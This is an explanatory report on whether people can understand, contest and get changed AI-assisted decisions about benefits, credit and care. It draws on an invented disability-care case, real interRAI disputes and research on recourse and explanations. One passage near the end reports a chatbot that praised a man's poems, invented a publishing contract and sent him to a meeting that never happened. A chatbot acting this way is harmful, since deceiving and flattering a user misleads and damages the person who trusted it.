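# Civil corrective capacity: can people understand, contest and change AI-assisted decisions?

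## What it takes to correct an AI-assisted decision

Civil corrective capacity is people's ability to learn the outcome of a computer-assisted decision about them and the reasons for it, to challenge it, and to get the decision or the system behind it changed. Such decisions now affect benefits, grades, jobs, credit, care and policing. The phrase is not an established term. Most of the relevant research appears under contestability, recourse, redress and accountability, so this report uses those terms from here on.

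An invented case shows what correcting an AI-assisted decision involves. Nora Whitcombe is 61, has multiple sclerosis and lives alone. A state programme pays for an aide forty hours a week. In March an assessor visits and fills in a form, and a scoring tool converts the answers into points that place her in one of five funding bands. Band four, which provides forty hours, starts at 50 points. Nora scores 47, which puts her in band three, and the agency cuts her hours to twenty-six.

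One answer on the form is wrong. The assessor recorded that Nora moves from bed to wheelchair "with supervision", which earns two points, but the aide lifts her, which earns six. With the right answer, she would have scored 51 and kept her hours. The assessor followed the agency's written guidance, which is to choose "supervision" for anyone who can bear weight for a few seconds, so other people are losing hours because of the same question.

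### From the letter to the repair

Seven things have to happen before this error is fully corrected. Nora has to learn that the agency made a decision and that a system shaped it, get the reasons for it, obtain the evidence, and find a forum where she can contest it. Then a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision has to examine her case, she has to receive a remedy, and the agency has to fix the fault for everyone else.

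The first step, learning that a score was used, is easy to underrate. The agency writes to Nora that it has "reviewed her needs" and doesn't mention the score. She would reasonably assume that the assessor had considered her condition and thought less help was enough, so she would reply with a doctor's note about how ill she is. If she knows that a score set the hours, she knows to challenge the answers and the cut-offs instead.

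The person next needs reasons, but a reason can be true and still useless, such as "You are in band three." *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a review of the design literature, adopts the scholar Claudio Sarra's requirement that an explanation cover both how the decision came about and why it was justified. For Nora, that means explaining how many points each answer received and why the agency treats a supervised transfer as a smaller need than a lift.

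Then she needs the completed form, the scoring rules and her aide's daily notes as evidence. A completed form was central to a real dispute in Nebraska, where the state had adopted interRAI, an assessment that started out in nursing homes, to set funding for people with disabilities. According to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*, Susan Browne asked for copies of her two adult sons' assessments and found that more than half the answers did not match their needs. The assessor had scored them as eating and using the bathroom with minimal supervision, but she says both sons need constant help. She had missed the assessments because she was away for cancer treatment. This is one side's account, since the agency would not discuss individual cases, but she could not have found those answers in a general description of the scoring.

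Two papers differ on who is responsible for finding the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat detecting it as part of the affected person's role in contesting a decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) says the operator should have to show that the decision was fair. The choice matters a good deal to Nora, who has no way of guessing that a rule about bearing weight exists.

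A forum is a body with a duty to hear the affected person, such as a review office, tribunal, court or ombudsman. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends clear eligibility, easy filing, plain-language notice of rights and support for the person, and adds that the provider should have no say over whether the forum has jurisdiction. A short deadline may force a family to appeal before it knows whether it has a case. Lehn Straub, whose son Doug dropped from Nebraska's "high" tier of need to "intermediate", had ten days to appeal if Doug was to keep his old funding in the meantime.

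A hearing's value depends on what the reviewer has the power to do. Nora's reviewer might be allowed to check the addition, change an answer, or depart from the band. Checking the addition would not help her. Even a reviewer who can change answers may not change the outcome, because in a banded score a correction matters only if it moves the total across a boundary. Someone with 44 points and the same wrong answer about the transfer would rise to 48 once it was corrected and still get twenty-six hours. Straub seems to have had this problem. Doug's index was 1.06, in a band running from 0.76 to 1.23, and when the family's attorney asked whether their points were moving him back towards "high", the answer was no. By the end of January 2026 Straub and 237 other families had appealed, and the agency, which rules on the appeals itself, had granted no reversals. That record gives other families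 little reason to appeal, though it doesn't show which decisions were wrong.

Huang and Grote set a lower standard of evidence for triggering a review than for overturning the decision. The aide's notes ("lifted client, 7.40") might be enough to get Nora a hearing, while a reversal might require evidence from an occupational therapist who has watched the transfer. Huang and Grote define contestability by the lower standard, so a decision can be contestable in their sense and still be upheld at every review.

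Suppose the reviewer reverses the decision. If Nora appealed too late to keep her old hours and the case took twenty-two weeks, she has lost 308 hours of help. Her sister covered some of those hours unpaid. Restoring forty hours from next Monday fixes only her future care. Reimbursing her for care she bought would make up for part of the loss, but not for the mornings she spent in bed without help.

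The reviewer corrected one answer on one form, but the guidance hasn't changed, and next week an assessor will tick "supervision" for somebody else. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes an earlier model, by Lyons and colleagues, that starts with the decision, followed by notice of it, notice of the right to contest it, an explanation, a channel for the challenge and a review. The model stops at the review, so it covers neither Nora's remedy nor the repair of the guidance. Complaints are the obvious way to trace one person's error to a fault that affects others too, if somebody reads them for patterns. In Australia, where an algorithm sets funding for older people's care at home, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal complaints watchdog, criticised the health department for making too little use of complaints to detect failures, according to SocialMag's *Aide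 à domicile*.

### Understanding, contesting, reorienting

The seven steps require three abilities. Understanding a decision means knowing that it happened, that a system shaped it, and on what grounds and evidence it was made. Contesting it means challenging it before someone who can reverse it, and receiving a remedy if the challenge is valid. Reorienting the system means changing its rules, design or purpose, or getting it withdrawn.

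Nora can fully understand the decision without being able to contest it, for example if she has the form and the guidance but the review office checks only arithmetic. She can also win her appeal without changing the guidance.

These steps can also happen out of order. A sympathetic reviewer might restore her hours because of a doctor's note without anyone noticing the answer about transfers, and the next assessment would then produce the same cut. Many older Australians may be contesting decisions without understanding them. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports about 800 requests for review since the new system began and says that people often do not know the specific reasoning behind their score.

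Indiana gave people denied Medicaid waivers a second chance before anyone outside the state agency could explain the first result. These waivers are public funding that lets disabled people live at home instead of in an institution. The state began using interRAI to decide who qualifies in January 2026, and denials surged. In August it paused determinations, ordered new assessments for people with pending denials and started to rescind denials under appeal, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026). These corrections went well beyond a single case. But The Arc of Indiana, a disability advocacy group, learned of the pause only through a public records request, and it was still asking how the agency turns interRAI answers into eligibility decisions.

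### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted decision | A decision about a person that a computer system made or materially shaped, whether or not a human signed it | The cut to twenty-six hours |
| Affected person | Someone the decision is about, or who bears its effects, as distinct from the system's user or operator | Nora, and the sister who fills in |
| Deployer | The agency or company that uses the system to make decisions | The state agency |
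| Contestability | The property of a decision process that lets affected people challenge a decision and have it changed if the challenge is good | A review that can alter the answer on transfers |
| Contestation | The act of challenging, by complaint, appeal, lawsuit, campaign or protest directed at an identifiable body | Her appeal |
| Reviewer | The person or body that reconsiders a contested decision | The hearing officer |
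| Recourse | What a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time | Nothing she could sensibly do |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output | "Had the form recorded a lift, you would have kept forty hours" |
| Remedy | What a successful challenge gives the person | Restored hours and reimbursement |
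| Reorientation | A change to the system, its rules or its purpose, including its withdrawal, beyond the single case | New guidance on transfers |
| Administrative burden | The learning, paperwork and psychological costs of dealing with an institution | Evenings spent on forms, and the dread of the next letter |

The definition of an AI-assisted decision is deliberately broad, so that it includes cases like Australia's home-care assessments. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the home-care tool as "a rules-based algorithm". The health department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence, according to the trade site HelloCare (2025). In emails that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, officials note that a human delegate formally decides each person's funding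 level, but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. Neither distinction helps an older person who gets too little care. Having a human make the final decision can even make it harder to challenge because, as Huang and Grote point out, the person must also work out what the human did with the machine's recommendation.

Recourse and contestability are easy to confuse because both aim at a better outcome. Huang and Grote distinguish them by whether the aim is to change a future decision (recourse) or a past one (contestation). Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by whether the decision is presumed valid. Recourse, which computer scientists have formalized as the problem of finding changes a person could make, presumes that it is. Contestability starts from the possibility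 that the decision is wrong. According to Nora's counterfactual explanation, the decision would have been different had she needed lifting. Treated as recourse, this amounts to advice to get sicker. But Nora does need lifting, so the explanation gives her grounds to challenge the decision.

Scholars disagree about how much contestability should cover. Huang and Grote treat it as information that an individual can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Alfrink and colleagues include the chance to intervene while developers are still designing the system. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside disputes about the deployer's own norms, so their account doesn't cover a claim that twenty-six hours is too few for anybody in band three. Reorientation often begins with such claims, and a literature confined to individual errors offers little help with them.

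It is also important to distinguish three rates. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, the overturn rate is the share of appeals that reverse the decision, and the correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that are eventually corrected. Suppose Nora's agency makes 1,000 cuts in a year, 200 of them wrong. Fifty people appeal and thirty win, all against wrong cuts. The appeal rate is 5 per cent, the overturn rate is 60 per cent and, if nothing else catches the errors, the correction rate is 15 per cent. An official could cite the overturn rate as proof that appeals work, even though 170 wrong cuts still stand. Appeal files alone are not enough to calculate the correction rate, because someone would also have to find out how many of the people who never appealed had a good case.

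### Who does the correcting

Nora's capacity to contest the decision depends on her health, time, money and who she knows. She sees only her own form, but an advocacy organisation with forty forms can notice the same answer on the same line of each and ask the agency what guidance it gives assessors. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) find that affected individuals usually act in response to a loss of their own, while public-interest groups either support them or act on behalf of people whose harm is diffuse or hard to trace. Groups can also bring cases that few individuals could manage alone, as in Idaho, where disabled adults challenged a care-budget formula in federal court. But a group can succeed without helping Nora, who stays in band three if the agency rewrites its guidance only for future assessments.

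Pi and colleagues count an action as contestation only if people direct explicit demands at identifiable actors. They distinguish it from resistance. If Nora learns to describe only her worst days to the assessor, for example, she may protect her hours, but nobody has to justify the form. They also distinguish it from co-design and consultation, where people offer input without making a direct challenge.

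Oversight by the deployer's own staff differs from the other two, but official statements often conflate it with them. Indiana's agency, which said throughout that it was "fully confident" in the tool, reviewed whether case managers were conducting assessments consistently and in line with state standards. That is worth knowing, but The Arc wanted to know how the scoring leads to a decision.

The same confusion appears in the Australian debate about overrides. Assessors there cannot change the algorithm's classification even when they judge it clinically wrong. Early guidance had promised them an override, but it was dropped before the tool went live, Liao reports for Aged Care Guide. The Ombudsman called the implementation "unreasonable" and recommended changing the law to let assessors override mistakes, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.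 His inquiry did not test whether the algorithm is clinically accurate, SocialMag notes. An override would probably catch some bad results before they reach anyone, but only the assessor could use it, so it would not help an older person whose assessor agrees with the algorithm. Drawing again on Sarra, Alfrink and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is not enough unless the affected person can exchange arguments with that human about the case. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) lists human oversight, transparency and review as separate needs.

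### The kinds of evidence

Several disciplines study whether people can do any of this in practice, using different methods. Philosophers and social scientists offer theories of why people need to contest decisions and why so few do. Formal analysts can prove what a given explanation establishes about an error, under assumptions that a real care agency may not meet. Statutes and judgments set out what people may demand, though they often get less. Experimenters can isolate the effect of an explanation or an appeal process, but their participants may have little at stake. Interviewers reach people who gave up, but only in small numbers. Appeal records cover far more decisions but leave out everyone who never appealed. Case histories trace a dispute through to a change in the system, and comparisons across many disputes are used to find what the successful ones have in common. Both methods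 favour disputes that somebody wrote about. Assessment tools turn these findings into questions for deployers, but even good answers have to be checked against what happens to someone like Nora.

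## Theories of why people need to contest decisions, and why few do

An agency that wanted to treat Nora well could spend its whole budget on better assessments and none on a review office. Defenders of contestability have to explain why that wouldn't be enough. The best-known defenders give different reasons: people with power should answer for how they use it, people accept decisions more readily when someone hears them out, and nobody can plan a life around decisions they can't reverse.

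### Answering to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition also excludes several things that a deployer might offer in place of review. If Nora's agency published its scoring rules online, that would be transparency. A forum could use the rules, but the agency wouldn't have to justify them to anyone. Accountability comes after the conduct, so asking disability groups for their views before buying the tool would be consultation. A standing panel of clients is closer to accountability, though Bovens notes that such panels often have no power to judge or sanction.

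The consequences don't have to be legal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot enforce their recommendations, but they can still get results because parliament may take the matter up with the minister. The Australian Ombudsman's criticism of the home-care tool is an example of this indirect pressure. A review office inside the agency can hold an assessor to account, since a superior counts as a forum, but it doesn't make the agency answer to anyone outside.

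The affected person also has to know whom to hold to account. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. An AI system adds the company that built the tool and the programmers who turned the policy into code. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, programmers given a vague policy may settle its meaning themselves, and the finished software can make it seem that nobody made the decision. One of Bovens's answers is to hold the organisation responsible as a single body. Nora would then not have to find out who wrote the guidance on transfers, but that person might never hear of her case.

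Bovens also reports the claim that the prospect of consequences makes agencies learn. Unlike his definition, evidence could disprove this claim. It would be weakened if agencies facing a strong forum repeated their errors as often as agencies facing none, or if they responded by writing more defensive letters without changing their rules. Bovens acknowledges that there can be too much accountability, with so many forums applying different standards that they get in the way of the work.

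### Being heard

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* summarises the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice as showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority gives an explanation they can follow and shows that it is neutral, respects them and lets them speak. A tool can score everyone correctly without doing any of this. If Nora gets no reasons for her band, it will look arbitrary to her even if it is correct.

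This gives the agency a good reason to offer a hearing, but it gives Nora a weaker reason to want one. If the hearing officer listens patiently, explains the bands and upholds the twenty-six hours, Nora may be readier to accept the cut, but she will still be fourteen hours short. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* identifies a similar limit in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It argues that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but that they can legitimate only how a company uses its power over speech and leave open why the company should have that power. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises a similar concern about debates over fairness. Reducing the gap in error rates between racial groups doesn't address people's objections to the use of facial analysis for oppression, and arguing about the gap may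 help sustain the institution that uses the technology.

Tyler's theory would be weaker if people who received an explanation and a chance to speak accepted adverse decisions no more readily than people who received only the result. If people were just as accepting after a sham hearing, where the reviewer had no power to change anything, that would not count against the theory, but it would weaken the argument for contestability, because their acceptance would be no sign that anyone was correcting errors.

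### Decisions people can plan around

Someone might count on a loan to buy a car, on the car to reach a better job, and on the job to support a family. Being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that people can make long plans like this only if they trust that they will be able to put things right when a decision goes against them. To show how far the damage from one decision can spread, they cite a New Jersey study in which 42 per cent of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45 per cent of those said they could not find another.

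They therefore call recourse a "modally robust" good, the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for something that provides a benefit across a range of possible circumstances. Pettit's example is friendship, since a friend would still take your side if it became inconvenient. By this standard, Nora could win her appeal and still lack recourse, if she would have lost with a less sympathetic officer or in a year when her sister was too ill to help with the forms. She can't make plans that depend on such luck. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also give a Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which recourse helps to protect.

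They use "recourse" more broadly than most computer scientists do, to mean both changing oneself to satisfy the rule and correcting a false record, which they call appeal. Their model letter to a rejected person handles both. It lists the changes that would have produced a favourable result. It then tells anyone who already fits that description, as Nora does, which authority to contact, and gives everyone else a deadline for making the changes.

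Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also object to the assumption that people must do all this alone. In the usual mathematical formulation, *x* stands for the person's recorded features and *f* for the model, and the person has recourse if some available action *a* turns an unfavourable result, *f(x)* = −1, into a favourable one, *f(x + a)* = 1. The formula doesn't specify who performs the action, but designers tend to assume it is the person concerned. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment. They want systems to let relatives or appointed representatives act for people in that position.

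Advice about what to change also depends on somebody's estimate of how hard each change is. In one paper's example, a university rejects a student with a grade average of 3.0 and a test score of 1,200, who could get in by raising the average to 3.6 or the score to 1,500. The paper treats raising the average by 0.1 as equal in effort to raising the score by ten points. Raising the average to 3.6 should therefore take as much effort as gaining 60 points on the test, and the retake requires 300. But the paper miscalculates the 60 as 600 and so recommends the retake. A real applicant who received a letter with that mistake would have little chance of spotting it.

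The rule may change while the person is working to meet it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that the institution honour its advice until a stated expiry date, or apply whichever version of the rule is milder. Computer scientists have more often looked for advice that will still work after the model is updated, which they call robust recourse. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that robust recourse pushes people towards majority behaviour and can worsen existing disparities, because it places the whole burden of keeping the advice valid on individuals.

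Some routes to a better decision are too hard to recommend. Telling a would-be pilot with poor eyesight to have risky surgery implies that those who refuse have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest limiting the effort a system may recommend, and telling people honestly when even the easiest route exceeds that limit. If this happens to many people, they see it as a sign that structural reform is needed. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes judging recourse by the capability approach, which is based on what people are actually able to do and be. By that standard, a route that people can't use in practice would presumably count for little.

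Venkatasubramanian and Alfano see no need to choose between improving recourse and relieving the poverty that makes a single refusal so damaging, though critics might call recourse a distraction from that poverty. A later summary by Alfano, *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2023), treats recourse as a second line of defence, after accurate systems and a refusal to use bad ones. He thinks Australia would have been better off never using Robodebt, an automated scheme that led to nearly half a million false accusations of welfare fraud.

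If the theory is right, people who know they can get a bad decision reversed should plan further ahead and trust institutions more than people who don't. The theory would look much weaker if they did neither, or if a secure income gave people the same confidence without any right of appeal.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

These arguments are more useful once somebody challenges a decision, but often nobody does. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), by the law and society scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, offers an explanation. A dispute begins when a person recognises an experience as an injury (naming). The person then holds someone else at fault (blaming) and asks that party for a remedy (claiming). People drop out at every stage. For example, asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only when shipyard workers stopped taking for granted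 that years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath.

An AI system can prevent naming by hiding the injury. A job applicant rejected by a filter may hear nothing, as many applicants rejected by human recruiters do. Nora, by contrast, knows that her hours fell. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that a system's design can obscure failures that many people share, so the people affected may never discover that they have a common cause.

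Those who do recognise a loss may blame themselves, particularly if the letter lists things they could have done differently. Or they may blame the assessor, who was following guidance. It is hard to identify who is responsible when many people contributed to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

The system that receives a claim must then have a way to record it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that people can give an automated process only the kinds of evidence its software has a field for. In one care assessment, the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Someone could tell a loan officer about a mistake in their credit file, but an online application may have no place to mention it.

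In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three kinds of burden that a process like this places on a person. Nora faces a learning cost when she works out what a band is, a compliance cost when she collects the aide's notes before the deadline, and a psychological cost when she describes to a stranger how she gets out of bed. The same form is a bigger obstacle for someone who is ill or short of money. Herd and Moynihan argue that governments often impose such burdens on purpose, to restrict a programme without openly cutting it.

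A scoring tool adds to the learning costs, because Nora has to understand points and cut-offs as well as the eligibility rules. The tool could also reduce those costs if the agency, which already holds her completed form, sent her a copy with the points printed beside each answer.

The two theories suggest different remedies, so trying the remedies would test the theories. If an agency sent some people a letter that mentioned the score and gave reasons, and far more of them appealed, that would suggest that naming and blaming had been the obstacle. If the letter made no difference but a pre-filled appeal form and a free adviser did, the obstacle was probably the effort and expense of appealing. If nothing helped, both theories would look doubtful, and people may expect to lose, as families in Nebraska had reason to. Some people will also believe that the decision was right. A low appeal rate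 is compatible with all these explanations, so somebody has to ask the people who never appealed why they didn't.

### The dispute over individual appeals

Scholars disagree about whether more individual appeals would be an improvement. Defenders argue that an agency owes each person a decision based on the right facts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also argues for keeping reason-giving and review, because automated systems mostly take over the work of bureaucracies that had these protections. In the paper's account, institutions adopted them because human decision-makers are inscrutable and make mistakes, so the common objection that people can't fully explain their everyday choices either is no reason to drop them.

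The case against appeals comes from the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, and begins with accuracy. Citing research that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, the essay claims that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Appeals do increase errors whenever reviewers spoil more correct decisions than they fix wrong ones. Suppose forty families appeal against predicted exam grades, and ten of the grades are wrong. If the reviewers correct eight of those but also raise twelve grades that were correct, the number of wrong grades rises from ten to fourteen.

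This could happen, but one of the essay's examples points the other way. MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and roughly 85 per cent of those tags were false. When human staff worked with the system, the figure was about 44 per cent. The essay fairly compares that to flipping a coin, but it is also about half the machine's error rate. It also matters what the reviewer's disagreement is based on. A reviewer who changes a score on a hunch may well do harm, but Nora's reviewer would have the aide's notes, which the tool never had.

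The essay also expects appeals to make results more unequal than the machine alone would have, and this objection is harder to answer. Families with money and confidence are more likely to appeal, so the errors left uncorrected will tend to be those affecting everyone else. If a grading model already favours wealthy schools, appeals help the wealthy students it marked down but don't correct the grades of those it marked up. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who were not writing about exam grades, observe that well-off people already have recourse. They can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket or use back channels to get a son into university, and they could still do so if formal appeals were abolished. A formal appeal could therefore narrow the gap, but probably only if people who can't manage one alone get help.

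Appeals that consider only individual results also leave a faulty rule in place, as in Nora's case, and can make the agency's safeguards look better than they are. The essay proposes shifting the appeal from whether the agency classified someone wrongly to whether the instrument itself works badly. Such a challenge would examine whether the instrument's design produces a high rate of error, whether vulnerable groups bear more of the errors, and whether the designer can justify its choices in light of the best available technology. The essay would assign these questions to a mandatory audit or an ombudsman rather than to individual lawsuits, because the people who complain give a partial and perhaps distorted picture.

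That seems right about how common an error is, but auditors still need complaints. An auditor who checked whether assessors were following the guidance would pass Nora's form, because her assessor did follow it. Only someone who knows that the aide lifts her can see that the guidance is wrong. An audit can then count how many other people the guidance has affected.

Evidence could help resolve part of this dispute. Independent assessors could re-examine a sample of decisions without knowing which ones reviewers had reversed. If the reversals were mostly mistakes, the defenders of appeals would lose their argument about accuracy, though not the one about dignity. The critics' case would be weaker if poorer people appealed wrong decisions as often as richer people did, or if agencies regularly rewrote a rule after losing several appeals over it.

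### Getting the system changed

It usually takes a group to bring those several appeals together. Cohen and Suzor, who write mainly about AI companies, argue that people need ways to challenge decisions collectively. They draw on another of Pettit's ideas, that citizens in a democracy should be able to contest decisions through bodies such as courts and ombudsmen as well as by voting. A poll or a vote can miss a harm to a small group because the majority may never notice it. Cohen and Suzor list three conditions for public contestability: the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information. Organising lets people pool money and expertise, but it takes time and can be exhausting. Consultations run by the company are easier to join, but the company decides what is discussed and can later claim to have considered all sides. The argument would be much weaker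 if companies changed harmful systems as readily after their own consultations as after outside challenges.

A group's evidence still has to reach someone who can act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, calls this "authoritative corrigibility". It requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that is open to review, and the practical power to carry out that response. An advisory panel fails if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. The authority may keep the system if it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision.

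Tran's companion idea, "retained option value", is the practical ability to change course after an institution has committed to a technology. He illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, a committee can order staff to stop using a system, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. In the other, switching suppliers would be easy, but no one has a duty to consider a well-founded challenge. Nora's agency might end up like the first hospital if it laid off its experienced care planners once the tool arrived. If a court then suspended the tool, nobody left at the agency would know how to set people's hours. Tran acknowledges that keeping such staff costs money. He regards a list of other vendors or a right to end the contract as weak evidence that an institution could leave its vendor. A tested data transfer and a funded continuity plan are stronger evidence.

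Tran drew both ideas, along with five broader conditions for collective learning, from existing literature. He has not tested whether institutions with these features correct themselves more often. He says a test would need a record that follows a particular concern to a named decision-maker and, where warranted, to a change in practice. A cancelled contract alone would prove little, since the cause might be a budget cut. It would weaken the theory if institutions with a clear route and a working fallback ignored good evidence as often as other institutions did. The theory would also seem less important if public scandal regularly forced out systems that had neither.

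In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) thinks that most of this discussion starts too late. Recourse begins once the goal is fixed, such as a loan or a university place, and doesn't address how the person came to want it. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's contrast between opting, where a person knowingly faces a life-changing choice, and drifting, where they slide into a future through inertia. Ji thinks AI systems that rank careers or assess someone's "fit" can make drifting feel like opting, because they influence which futures seem desirable or within reach.

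A good example of what Ji has in mind is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganising the junior jobs it leads to. Nobody has made an adverse decision about this student, so there is nothing to appeal. In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's terms, the student may never get as far as naming a loss. Ji's most striking case fits less well. A chatbot praised a Guangdong security guard's poems, invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to meet an agent who never came. That was plain deception, which ordinary objections to false information cover.

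Families, schools and advertisers have always influenced what people think they can become, and Ji gives no measure of how much AI adds. The argument is also hard to refute, because a person who is happy with their choice might be under the illusion. Researchers could still test it by giving some school-leavers a ranked list of careers from an AI system and others an open conversation with an adviser, then following both groups for a few years. If the first group had considered as wide a range of careers as the second, could explain as well why they had turned the others down, and changed direction as readily when things went badly, it would be hard to maintain that the system had weakened their ability to choose.

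## What an explanation must contain to support a challenge

People who want to dispute a decision depend on the deployer for most of the facts. Computer scientists have worked much harder on advice about getting a better result next time than on information that would show the last result was wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a hypothetical lender multiplies an applicant's income in thousands of dollars by 0.5, subtracts 10 for each default on record, and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. Ruth earns $30,000 and has one recorded default, so she scores 15 − 10 = 5 and the lender turns her down.

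### Advice that hides the error

The recourse formula in the previous section asks whether any available change would turn a refusal into an approval. Computer scientists usually want the smallest such change, which makes recourse an optimisation problem:

minimise *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′)* = approve

Again, *x* is the person's recorded features and *f* is the rule, while *x′* is the altered features and *d* is the distance between *x* and *x′*. Designers usually allow only changes that a person can make. Ruth can't undo a default, so only her income can change, and the answer is an income of $40,000, because 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10. The lender can give her this as a counterfactual explanation: "If you had earned $40,000, we would have approved your loan."

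But the default belongs to another woman with the same name. Ruth's true score is 15, and the lender should have approved her. The explanation describes the rule accurately, but nothing in it would make her suspect a mistake. She might spend three years working her way up to $40,000 when $20,000 would have been enough with a clean record.

The formula can't reveal the error because *x* is whatever the lender recorded, true or not. A counterfactual such as "If you had no defaults, we would have approved your loan" would have helped, because it would puzzle someone who has never defaulted. But a designer looking for practical advice would exclude it because nobody can act on it. Huang and Grote find the same conflict in discrimination cases. The features that matter there, such as race and age, are mostly ones that people can't change, so a counterfactual chosen for recourse will seldom support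 a challenge.

### Wrong by what standard

Calling the refusal wrong requires some idea of the right decision. Freiesleben and colleagues take their standards from the deployer's aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* = 1 if Ruth would repay and *y* = 0 if she wouldn't. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches *y*.

Nobody can observe *y* on the day of the application, so the lender estimates the probability of repayment and lends if it exceeds a threshold, *τ*. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it applies that threshold to *p(x)*, the true probability of repayment given the person's true features. The actual decision relies on a model's estimate of that probability and on the features in the file, and an error in either can make it wrong.

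A decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one, and normatively contestable if it differs from *y*. If the lender's score is a sound guide to repayment, Ruth's refusal is epistemically contestable, because the same rule would approve her on her true record. It is also normatively contestable if she would repay the loan. A lender can make an epistemically correct loan to someone who then loses her job and defaults.

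Freiesleben and colleagues chose the deployer's own standards because people settle most disputes by negotiating with the deployer rather than in court. A lender can dismiss someone else's idea of fairness more easily than proof that it has turned away a good customer.

By this definition, Ruth's refusal is contestable even if she never hears about the default. Huang and Grote define contestability by the information a person receives, so they would say she can't contest the refusal until the lender gives her some basis for demanding a review. A deployer needs the first definition to decide who should win a dispute, and Huang and Grote's to decide what to tell everyone.

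### An error somewhere nearby

Counterfactuals are one of several methods for explaining a model without examining its internal workings. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) feeds the model many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula's weights indicate which features raise or lower the output for similar applicants. Anchors searches for a short rule about some of the applicant's features that, when met, almost always keeps the output the same even when the other features change.

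An applicant can check these explanations against common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on the German Credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. Their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Refusing a loan because the requested amount is 38 too low seems to be an obvious mistake.

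If two nearly identical people ought to get the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal. The lender may have been right to refuse the applicant as a bad risk, in which case the model's error is that it would have approved her for a slightly larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" when the decision for that person or for someone similar is incorrect. They prove that a conflict between a counterfactual and common sense shows only that the decision is somewhere contestable.

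LIME establishes even less. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is *x*, between 0 and 1, and the lender requires more than 0.5. Its model estimates the chance as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. Around an applicant at 0.6, the estimate falls as the true chance rises, and LIME would show this. The estimates are also badly off. For example, the model gives an applicant at 0.55 a 0.9 chance of repaying. But for everyone within 0.1 of the applicant at 0.6, both the estimate and the true chance are above 0.5, so the lender correctly approves them all and none of them has a decision worth challenging.

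For Anchors, the researchers used a simpler model that refused anyone with certain types of checking account who wanted a loan longer than 31.5 months. They compared this with a common-sense rule that people with good savings should get such loans. Ten applicants in the training data fell under both rules. If the savings rule is right, the model was wrong about those ten, but most people it refused under the anchor were not among them. An applicant among the ten would have a real case, but it would rest entirely on the savings rule, which the lender might not accept.

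Common sense can also be mistaken. Lenders have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from irregular self-employment. The example of the 38 is also more extreme than a competent lender would be likely to produce, although the proofs don't depend on the model behind it. That model was a decision tree that the researchers let grow without limit. It classified 68 per cent of test cases correctly, whereas approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

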